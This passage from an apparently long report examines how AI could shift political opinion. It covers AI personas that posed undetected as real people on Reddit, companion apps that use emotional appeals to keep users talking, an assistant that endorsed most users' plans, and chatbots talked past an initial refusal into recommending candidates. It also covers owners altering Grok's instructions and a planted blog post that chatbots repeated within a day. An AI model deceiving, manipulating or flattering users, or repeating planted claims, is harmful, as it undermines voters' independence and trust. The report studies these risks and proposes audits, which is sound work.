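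The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they objected that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts used invented identities that were painful or politically charged, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. In response to the complaints, the researchers said that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, and that society needed to know the answer. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university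 issued a formal warning, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

Outsiders therefore have only a short draft to judge. The human figure is a weak comparison because the researchers didn't assign human commenters to posts at random, and many people on the forum write quick or careless replies. The posters had also asked to have their minds changed, which few voters do. A delta can mark a small change of view, and nobody checked whether it lasted. The experiment does show that AI accounts with invented lives can take part in a busy community for months without the moderators noticing. It offers no evidence about false consensus, because each account argued alone.

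### Whether supply or demand limits propaganda

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read, so adding more makes little difference unless more people want them. Most people see few of them because they get their news from a few familiar sources. The minority who consume a lot mostly seek them out and usually agree with them already. Better quality may not help much either, since crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them, and readers may still distrust a polished article from a website they don't know. Simon and Altay made a similar case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a year in which AI had little visible effect on elections around the world.

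The operations that developers caught fit this argument. Almost no one read the thousands of articles from the French agency, while one radio station reached a national audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps propagandists produce more content and translate it, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. More than two years later, DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still considered it an open question whether the extra output influences public opinion.

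The usual reply is that this record mainly concerns bulk posting, while a swarm would try to win people's trust directly. A persona in a village group posts where people are already paying attention, whereas a fake newspaper has to attract readers. If the persona gives useful advice about planning applications for a year, it becomes one of the familiar sources that Simon and colleagues expect people to rely on. It also doesn't depend on demand for propaganda, because people came to the group for something else. People infer what their neighbours think from whoever speaks, so a few such accounts could matter in a group where most members only read.

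This reply is plausible, and the Reddit experiment supports the part about fitting in. But trust takes time to build, even for a machine, and each persona builds it with only one small audience. To influence a national election this way, an operator would need to maintain convincing personas in thousands of groups without a mistake by one exposing the rest. AI reduces the labour this takes, and the method seems most likely to work first in local contests, such as a referendum on a dam. Outsiders would also be least likely to notice a false consensus there, because few researchers or journalists watch a village forum.

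Defences against fake crowds may give large accounts more influence. Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms and users who no longer trust ordinary accounts may rely instead on famous names and large followings. Crowds of unknown accounts would then be less useful to propagandists, but large accounts can also spread false material, as three did with the fake Senate video. According to KPBS, one of the three had openly advertised for paid partnerships.

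## Influence through assistants that people rely on

A campaign's chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it, whereas people open an ordinary assistant themselves when they want information, advice or company. The assistant could then influence them in several ways. It could give mostly facts that favour one side, which might affect even a first-time user. It could be right so often that people trust its answers without checking them. Or people could grow fond of it over many conversations and treat its opinions like a friend's, as Harari expected. Experiments show that slanted answers shift political opinions and that people often defer to AI advisers. People also become attached to chatbots, but nobody appears to have measured whether this makes them easier to persuade about politics.

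### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% began by asking what the thing was. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plans with the assistant.

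Opinions and budgets moved towards the assistant's side, even among people from the opposite party. After using the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Recognising the bias did not seem to protect people, although the researchers could not randomly assign who recognised it.

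These hidden instructions were heavy-handed, but assistants can also shift opinions without any. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study of 1,912 people who read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. GPT-4o's default summaries were accurate, but people who read them formed slightly more liberal opinions of the events than people who read the Wikipedia entries. The study doesn't show which source is closer to neutral.

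A chatbot can have a similar effect on how people plan to vote. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 American voters each had a five-exchange conversation with a language model that nobody had told to persuade them. The Democratic nominee's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two voters in a hundred switching sides. But this compares voters' choices before and after the conversation, and just thinking about the candidates for several minutes might also have changed some minds.

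Writing assistants can shift opinions too. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an early experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose software suggested text favouring one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. A larger study with 2,582 participants followed in March 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased suggestions moved people's opinions by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was apparently enough. About three-quarters of the people who got AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that the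 AI could make mistakes did not protect them.

A more pointed warning does have some effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. The study's preprint reports that agreement with the misconceptions fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 with the strongest one. The warning removed a little over a quarter of the effect. But the model was instructed to be truthful, so a politician could use the same warning to discredit an accurate assistant.

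Daniel Karell, senior author of the Yale study, suggests that small effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some support for this from outside politics. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and their own judgements became more biased after they repeatedly saw a biased AI's answers. Political slant might build up in the same way, or it might level off once someone has heard most of one side's case.

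### Deference to an adviser with a good record

It is sensible to trust an adviser who is usually right, but risky to keep trusting it after somebody has changed what it recommends. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of their answers with an adviser. The researchers chose which answer the adviser would argue for, so that it built a good or bad record in the first four discussions and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

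In one experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another person, and participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. When GPT-5 had been right in all four earlier discussions, 90% of participants adopted its answer in the fifth, compared with 55% when it had been right in only two. About half of the answers it argued for in the fifth discussion were wrong. Past accuracy made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of participants after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

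Another experiment tested whether people notice on their own that an AI has a bad record. The AI argued for the wrong answer on the final question, which was always one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows the share of participants the AI talked out of their correct answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
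| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record had no detectable effect, since the difference in the bottom row could be chance. Even people who realised that an AI was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it about as likely that the AI had made mistakes as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

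Voters get very little feedback of this kind on political questions. A voter who asks an assistant what a dam would cost may not find out for ten years whether the answer was fair. The same voter can see within minutes whether the assistant's recipe or spreadsheet formula works, and may come to trust the assistant about the dam as well. This is the most worrying way deference could affect politics, but Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over from one subject to another. Political opinions may also be harder to change than answers to physics puzzles.

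People can trust an AI adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect of several pounds.

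One likely reason for the null result is that ChatGPT mostly agreed with people. It endorsed what they were already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in the conversations it suggested an average of £37. The habit of agreeing therefore limits how far an ordinary assistant will move its users, although *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that it may harden the opinions they already have. An owner could override the habit with instructions. The canvassing AI described earlier, which was instructed to raise money, clearly increased donations.

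### Attachment over many conversations

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an assistant that remembers its user is more likely to become a friend. Each of the 992 participants discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the person, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

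People felt slightly closer to the chatbot after each session, and also found it more competent and useful. But the personalised versions did no better on any of these measures, even though people noticed the personalisation. They also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from the personalised versions. These results fit the small gains from one-off personal targeting and suggest that closeness depends more on time spent with the chatbot than on stored data. However, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the version that remembered them, which would interest a propagandist.

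The study also found that people who used the version with memory or the version without personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If that lasted, they might hear fewer opinions that could correct a slanted assistant's advice. But the study had no group that went without a chatbot for the week, so some of the changes over time may have other causes. It did not test political advice.

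*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with its users to a greater or lesser degree. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version were 4.93 percentage points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. After one exposure, the difference was only 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance. So weeks of friendly conversation can change a general belief, though an AI can probably influence beliefs about AI more easily than beliefs about taxes.

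Attachment doesn't seem to require a specially designed companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a generic chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companions, though people who had never wanted a companion might react differently. Some companion apps also use emotional appeals to keep people talking after they mean to leave. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), these appeals work partly by making users curious and partly by provoking them to object to the manipulation. This is evidence that companion apps can influence behaviour, although staying longer in a chat is a much smaller change than voting differently.

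Researchers could test Harari's claim directly by randomly giving people either a warm or a businesslike assistant for a few months, then having both versions make the same case for a dam. If the warm assistant changed more minds, attachment itself would be a political tool.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters already ask assistants about elections. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, surveyed Scots in the week before their 2026 parliamentary election. Only 7% had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, though the figure was 13% among those aged 16 to 24. Another 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election, and 13% thought AI-generated political information was very or completely accurate.

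Even 7% is several times the share of voters likely to talk to a campaign's chatbot. If assistants affected those voters as much as they affected the participants in Potter and colleagues' study, the gap between two candidates would change by 0.07 × 3.9, or about 0.27 percentage points. If a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the change would be 0.09 points, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.05 for campaign texting. This calculation assumes that all assistants lean the same way and that voters have no other reason to distrust them.

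Several groups have tested what AI assistants tell voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published in November 2026, describes a test of seven American services by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about a third of the time, and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. Anthropic objected that the automated testing may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, but the researchers said a separate check through the ordinary website gave comparable results.

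Error rates were higher in Scotland. The think tank Demos asked five services 75 questions and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers, according to Digital Trends. Lepper (2026) reports that ChatGPT got the date of the election wrong by more than two months. Local Government Lawyer reports that some answers included an invented candidate or a made-up scandal. Demos ran its test on a single day, and one of the five services was the companion app Replika, which had errors in more than half of its answers. There is also far less text online about a Scottish election than about an American one.

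NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All of them declined at first, but after one or two more prompts in which the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated views. An initial refusal is therefore a weak safeguard, although this was hardly manipulation, since the voter had asked for left-leaning or right-leaning candidates.

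Assistants can also make serious mistakes when matching voters to parties. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested ChatGPT and Gemini before the Hungarian election of April 2026. It wrote five sets of political views, each copied from the positions of one party on the ballot. It then asked each service which party a voter with those views should choose and how closely each party matched, and repeated every question ten times.

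Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza, Hungary's main opposition party, in 90% of tests that used Tisza's own positions. In the preliminary results, Gemini always recognised the views of the governing party, Fidesz, but ChatGPT did so only half the time. Across both chatbots, 96% of answers included at least one party that was not on the ballot. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the study does not claim the chatbots affected the result.

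### Error, unintended bias and deliberate steering

A wrong polling date is an error if it is equally likely to mislead supporters of any party. Errors can stop people voting, but they favour one side only if the other side's voters ask more often or get most of the wrong answers. An assistant is biased if its answers consistently lean in one direction. The bias can be unintended, as when the training text contains more from one side, or it can be deliberate steering. Unintended bias and deliberate steering may affect a voter in the same way, but they need different remedies.

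ChatGPT's treatment of Tisza looks like unintended bias. The party rose to prominence only after 2024, so older training text would have contained little about it, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had engineered the result. In another Hungarian test, services differed in which party's claims they got wrong. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's campaign messages in five of eight answers, while Copilot made no such mistakes about Fidesz but made five about Tisza's claims.

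Models from rival companies sometimes share a political leaning. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) found that the associations six leading models made strongly favoured Democrats over Republicans. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models in 14 languages and found that larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left, most of all in English. Common training data or post-training methods are a more likely explanation than a plot. But a shared leaning is worse for voters than one confined to a single assistant, because switching assistants won't correct it.

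### Who could steer an assistant

An owner has the most control over an assistant, since it chooses the instructions, training and sources. The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, and started publishing them. These incidents show how easily someone inside a company can change what a widely used chatbot tells people, whether or not the owner ordered it, though they don't show that users changed their minds as a result.

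An owner can also steer an assistant openly. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, to counter what it considered Wikipedia's bias. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the same subjects. Many pairs were very similar, but where they differed substantially, Grokipedia leaned further to the right. Someone who checked a few articles at random could easily miss this.

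A government can impose a slant on AI assistants by law. Since 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Such a law could reach further than one company's steering because it also applies to every legal competitor.

Outsiders who can't change an assistant's instructions can still change the web pages it reads. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to repeat. Missouri candidate Dustin Lloyd did this by putting a page of questions and answers on his campaign website, and chatbots then began to connect his background with his policies. A BBC journalist tried it with a false claim. According to Digital Trends, he spent about 20 minutes on a blog post declaring himself the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter, and within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, but not Claude,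 were repeating parts of it.

Nobody else had written about that subject, so the fake post had no competing sources. It would be much harder to plant a story about a president, whom thousands of other pages describe. It would be easier to plant one about an obscure candidate or a local referendum on a dam, and voters in such contests also have fewer other sources. Answers about attacks on candidates may also be easier to manipulate. When researchers asked the American chatbots about opponents' criticisms of candidates, the answers generally cited less trustworthy websites.

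### How to detect a slant

One user can rarely detect a slant, because each answer may be accurate and reasonable by itself. An auditor can look for a pattern by asking the same question many times, for example about the dam, and recording whether each answer begins with an argument for or against it. If the assistant begins with an argument in favour 55% of the time, rather than an even-handed 50%, the auditor would need about 780 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can collect that many cheaply. The Hungarian test repeated each question only ten times, so it could detect only very large distortions.

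Auditors can also swap the names of two parties in otherwise identical questions, but a fair assistant may answer the two versions differently because the parties have done different things. Or they can compare an assistant's answers with another source, as Mohammadi and Yasseri did, though that source may have its own slant.

Publishing an assistant's instructions would expose the crudest kind of steering, but not a slant that comes from training or from changes inside the model. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, researchers shifted models' political leaning by adjusting a few internal components while the models ran, without retraining them or giving them new instructions. Auditors would have to detect such a change from the models' answers.

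A slant aimed at particular users would be even harder to find. The Hungarian researchers used sessions with no history, which makes results easier to compare, but this method would miss an assistant that favoured the dam only when talking to undecided voters. To catch that, auditors could build up accounts with different histories or ask real users to donate their conversations.

Even a clear pattern in an assistant's answers doesn't prove intent. A sudden shift on one subject, with no change elsewhere, would suggest that somebody intervened. Regular testing can detect such a shift, so it is more informative than a single audit before an election. To find out who made the change and why, investigators would need the company's internal records. People discovered Grok's altered instructions because users could get the chatbot to reveal them, or because its replies were absurdly off topic.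 An owner who slightly changed which facts an assistant selects might leave no such clues.

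## Whether a far more capable AI would persuade far better

The old argument concerns an AI much more powerful than any that researchers have tested on voters. So far, models have become more persuasive only slowly as developers trained them with more computing power, and there seems to be limited room to make them more persuasive within a single conversation. Researchers know much less about how much an AI could influence people who trust it over months of contact. A more persuasive AI would also matter far more in a country where nobody could argue back.

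### The case for large gains

Developers did not build most of today's models to persuade. Jones and Bergen point out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for whatever gets results, has produced programs that play Go better than the people who trained them. A model rewarded whenever a listener changed their mind might likewise find arguments that work for reasons its developers can't explain.

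Attempts to train AI to persuade have so far used little data. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, with participants paid $20 an hour to talk and then report their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the scoring model in their 2025 experiments on about one five-hundredth as many conversations. The model also chose only among replies written under the same instruction, so the researchers think its gain in persuasiveness is probably a minimum.

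A company with a popular assistant could collect this kind of feedback without paying anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of the transcripts from their 2026 study private, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model.

However, persuasion is harder to practise than Go. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules always determine who won. Collecting listeners' opinions takes longer, and people may not say what they really believe, or may believe something else next month. Engagement is easier to measure but can be misleading. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reviews research in which a small model trained on engagement with real tweets outperformed GPT-4, but people often share a tweet because they already agree with it, so sharing doesn't show that the tweet persuaded them.

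Simulated listeners would be cheaper than real ones. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), stronger models kept becoming more persuasive over six exchanges with a simulated person, while weaker ones levelled off sooner. Models were also much more persuasive when given the simulated person's full profile. Personal information has added very little to persuasion with real people, so a model that practised on simulated people might learn tricks that work only on them.

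Voice and video could make an AI seem warmer, but voice would also slow it down, because nobody can follow speech as fast as these models write. The AI lost its lead over champion debaters when researchers held it to the debaters' speed and length. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text. Memory looks promising in theory, but it did not make people feel closer to a chatbot in Google DeepMind's five-day trial.

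### The case for a ceiling

Barnes also presents an evolutionary argument against large gains. People have always stood to benefit from manipulating each other, and those who were easy to manipulate would have lost out. We should therefore not expect to find easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does in important matters.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a similar case. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Communication could survive only because people check what they hear against what they already know and look for signs that a speaker is dishonest or incompetent. McKenna draws on this work to argue that there may be limits to how far people can be persuaded, whatever the technology.

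History gives this some support. Barnes mentions MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, which had little success, though it may have been badly run. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite all the money campaigns spent in those years.

Opinions also have limited room to move. Someone who already rates a dam at 90 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 10 points. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among the quarter of participants who initially agreed least, but 3.7 points among the quarter who agreed most. Opponents have more room to move but also more reasons to resist. After talking to the AI, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

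Skill also seems to matter less in persuasion than in chess, where a champion beats a beginner every time. The elite debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than ordinary online workers did. Within a group, persuaders' true abilities typically differed by about 0.7 points. One likely reason is that a listener's response depends heavily on things no speaker controls, such as their mood, their friends and what they have already heard. The AI still did far better than even the best human, so listeners could evidently be persuaded further than the most skilled humans had managed.

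The AI apparently achieved this by making more factual claims, which has diminishing returns. If each doubling of the number of claims adds about 1.3 points, another 5 points would take almost four doublings, from 37 claims to about 530. At the AI's current rate of roughly 48 words per claim, that is about 25,000 words, or more than an hour and a half of reading. A more capable AI would probably need better claims or a different way to persuade people.

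### Trusted and tireless speakers

Barnes's evolutionary argument covers short interactions with people we don't trust, so it doesn't cover an assistant that someone has used for a year and come to trust. The signs that people look for in a dishonest speaker may also be missing. A model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and Jones and Bergen note that it faces none of the social consequences that discourage people from lying. Participants in the 2026 study could not tell which persuaders made more false claims. This seriously weakens the idea that vigilance will protect people, at least from a persuader who types fast about a subject their audience doesn't know well.

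In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside expect increasingly human-like AI systems to gain persuasive power by forming lasting relationships with users. Barnes suggests comparing such an AI with an opinionated and charismatic spouse, who may influence a person far more than a canvasser does without arguing any better. Such an AI would not have to change someone's mind permanently, as long as the person trusted it and came back before the effect wore off.

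Suppose each conversation raises support for the dam by 12 points, and a third of that shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would approach 12 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 18 points just after each conversation, then fall to 6 before the next. With one a week, about three-quarters of the shift would survive until the next conversation, and the total would approach 50 points. How often people talk to the AI could therefore matter far more than a modest improvement in its skill.

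These figures are probably much too high, because a fifth conversation about the dam would contain little new. Shifts also don't fade at a steady rate. But Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, and it is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

### What the measured trend can predict

In the 2025 experiments, models became about 1.6 points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in training computation (95% range 1.1 to 2.1). If that trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest models at the time would gain about 3.2 points. The gap between two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training was slightly larger than that. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers helped run the experiments, concludes that post-training matters more than size.

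The trend also differed between two kinds of model. Each tenfold increase added 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but only an estimated 0.3 points, with a range from −1.2 to 1.9, among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. For the models people actually use, the data are therefore compatible with no trend or with one slightly steeper than the average.

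Even a reliable straight-line trend may not continue beyond the models tested, because a curve that is levelling off can look straight over the roughly 10,000-fold range of computation they covered. The table compares an invented line that rises by 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation with an invented S-shaped curve that can never exceed 16 points. Within the tested range, they always differ by less than 0.2 points, which is too little for these experiments to detect.

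| Computation, compared with the largest model tested | Effect on the straight line, in points | Effect on the levelling curve, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| 100 times | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 times | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20.8 | 15.4 |

In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and others compared short political messages by 24 models and found that persuasiveness increased less and less as models got larger. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly. A conversation demands more than a short message, so it may leave more room for improvement.

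The trend could also bend upwards. A model that could plan a year-long friendship around a political goal would have an ability that small models lack, and tests of nine-minute conversations would not reveal it. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation, which makes computation an imperfect measure of capability.

### Newer models

Chen and colleagues ran their two American experiments only about three months apart, but the second included newer models from three companies. The raw results aren't directly comparable, because Grok 4, which was tested in both, moved an average of 15.8% of people in the first and 11.8% in the second. This is probably because models in the second experiment always argued against the participant's own view. Comparing the other models with Grok 4 in each experiment partly corrects for this difference.

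| Company | Lead over Grok 4 in August 2025, in percentage points | Lead over Grok 4 in November 2025, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −0.4 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |
| Google | 1.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |

All three companies' newer models did better against Grok 4 than their older ones had. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, and Google's older model was a smaller, cheaper kind than its newer one. Together, the gains suggest that persuasiveness was still rising in late 2025, but they are too imprecise to show how fast.

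Other comparisons over time also suggest that newer models are more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which covers older models, found no consistent difference between AI and humans, whereas the 2026 study found that AI was clearly more persuasive than even experts. Its figure of 13.9 points is also higher than the 11.8 of the best model in the 2025 experiments. But the 2026 study always told the AI to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025, so some of that increase comes from the instruction. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

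### Warnings, labels and fact-checkers

A public that faced better persuaders might also become harder to persuade. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that societies notice new forms of manipulation and resist them, unlike software, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. The reply is that some political leaders have nevertheless gained enormous power before their societies could stop them.

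Warning people in advance seems to help only a little. In the experiments described earlier, neither a warning about a chatbot's political bias nor one about personality targeting eliminated the persuasive effect.

Barnes proposed a much harder test. Researchers would tell people that an AI might lie to them and could fake videos, then let them talk to it for as long as they liked. The AI would pass if, for the next few days, half of them trusted it more than any other source. Nobody appears to have run the test. Barnes gave a 15% chance that such an AI would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and a 30% chance for an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they can't check. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

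Labels that identify a message as AI-made have done even less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy messages with a label crediting an AI, a label crediting a human expert, or no label. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not detectably change how persuasive the messages were. This makes sense if people were responding to the arguments. Diplomatic Courier's *The Threat of Persuasive AI* adds that a label disappears when someone copies the text elsewhere. Labels should work better against a false consensus, because accounts marked as AI would no longer pass for ordinary citizens.

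An AI fact-checker could in principle keep up with an AI that makes dozens of claims. But in an experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024), ChatGPT's fact checks did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, even though it correctly identified most of the false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. More accurate models should make fewer such mistakes, but people would still have to use the fact-checker and believe it.

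Barnes recommends AI systems that filter out manipulative content, but the same essay describes as dangerous an assistant that people trust enough to let it choose and summarise their news. A filter would protect users from outside persuaders while giving its owner more power over those users. McKenna expects people to disagree about which uses of persuasive AI are legitimate, because they disagree about what is true. For example, opponents of the dam would be unlikely to trust a fact-checker that the government had chosen.

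### Rival persuaders

Opposing arguments can limit each other's influence without anyone having to rule on what is true. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that equally strong arguments from both sides of a political issue tended to cancel out, leaving opinions close to those of people who had heard neither. But in later experiments, where people heard the two sides weeks apart, the more recent argument often had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

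AI persuasion also seems to be reversible. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) found that a model was about as good at increasing people's belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it, and that a later corrective conversation undid the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

Competition may even favour the truth when people can check some of the evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The human judges could not read the story but could see verified quotations from it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. These questions had correct answers, whereas most political choices depend partly on values.

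Rival persuaders cancel out only if people hear both. Suppose one chatbot can move a listener 10 points towards supporting a dam, and another can move a listener 10 points towards opposing it. If everybody talks to both and the effects add up, average opinion doesn't change, even if both chatbots become twice as persuasive. But if 80% of people talk only to the chatbot in favour and 20% only to the one against, average opinion moves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour. If both chatbots were twice as persuasive, it would move 12 points.

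More capable AI therefore increases the advantage of whoever is already heard more. A government that controls which assistants its citizens may use would benefit fully from every improvement. In an open contest, most improvements would help both sides, unless one had a much better model. If one side's chatbot moved people 14 points and the other's 8, the first would gain a net 6 points even if everybody heard both.

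Even if campaigns had equal access to the models, the companies supplying them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Cheap persuasion could also help smaller campaigns compete, by giving a small charity or a village campaign an advocate as skilled as any its opponents could hire. That would help most where campaigns currently differ in how well they can argue, and least where one side owns the channel that carries the arguments.

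### Floridi and McKenna

In 2024 the philosopher Luciano Floridi warned of "hypersuasion", meaning relentless, cheap AI persuasion that is available everywhere and tailored to each person. According to McKenna, Floridi expects AI to become significantly more persuasive than people and so cause serious social and political problems. McKenna calls this alarmist but also rejects the view that AI adds little to existing mass persuasion. In McKenna's view, AI can be dangerous even if it argues no better than people, because whoever can afford it can produce arguments in enormous quantities.

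Floridi's prediction about persuasive power now looks better than it did when McKenna was writing, since models have clearly outperformed human experts at persuasion in text. His emphasis on tailoring looks weaker, because personal information added little in the largest experiment. The experiments don't show that AI can persuade almost anyone of anything, as the word "hypersuasion" might suggest, and most of the shift they measured faded within months.

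McKenna was too doubtful that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people, but his main worry does not depend on this. He fears that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that a society draws on when it discusses an issue. Even if every argument were sound, those actors would decide which sides were well represented. He thinks this could happen because only a handful of companies can afford to build and run persuasive models. That barrier is now lower, because the scoring method can turn even a model that runs on a laptop into a strong persuader. But a village campaign using such a model would still have to find people willing to talk to it, while the owner of a popular assistant already has millions of users.

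## What political and personal independence would lose

The owner of a popular assistant could shift the opinions of millions of people without lying to any of them. Whether those people would lose their independence depends on what independence means. This report has so far used the word for the ability to form and revise views and act on them without someone else's control. That definition combines ideas that philosophers usually treat separately, and those ideas give different answers in this case.

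### Three conceptions of independence

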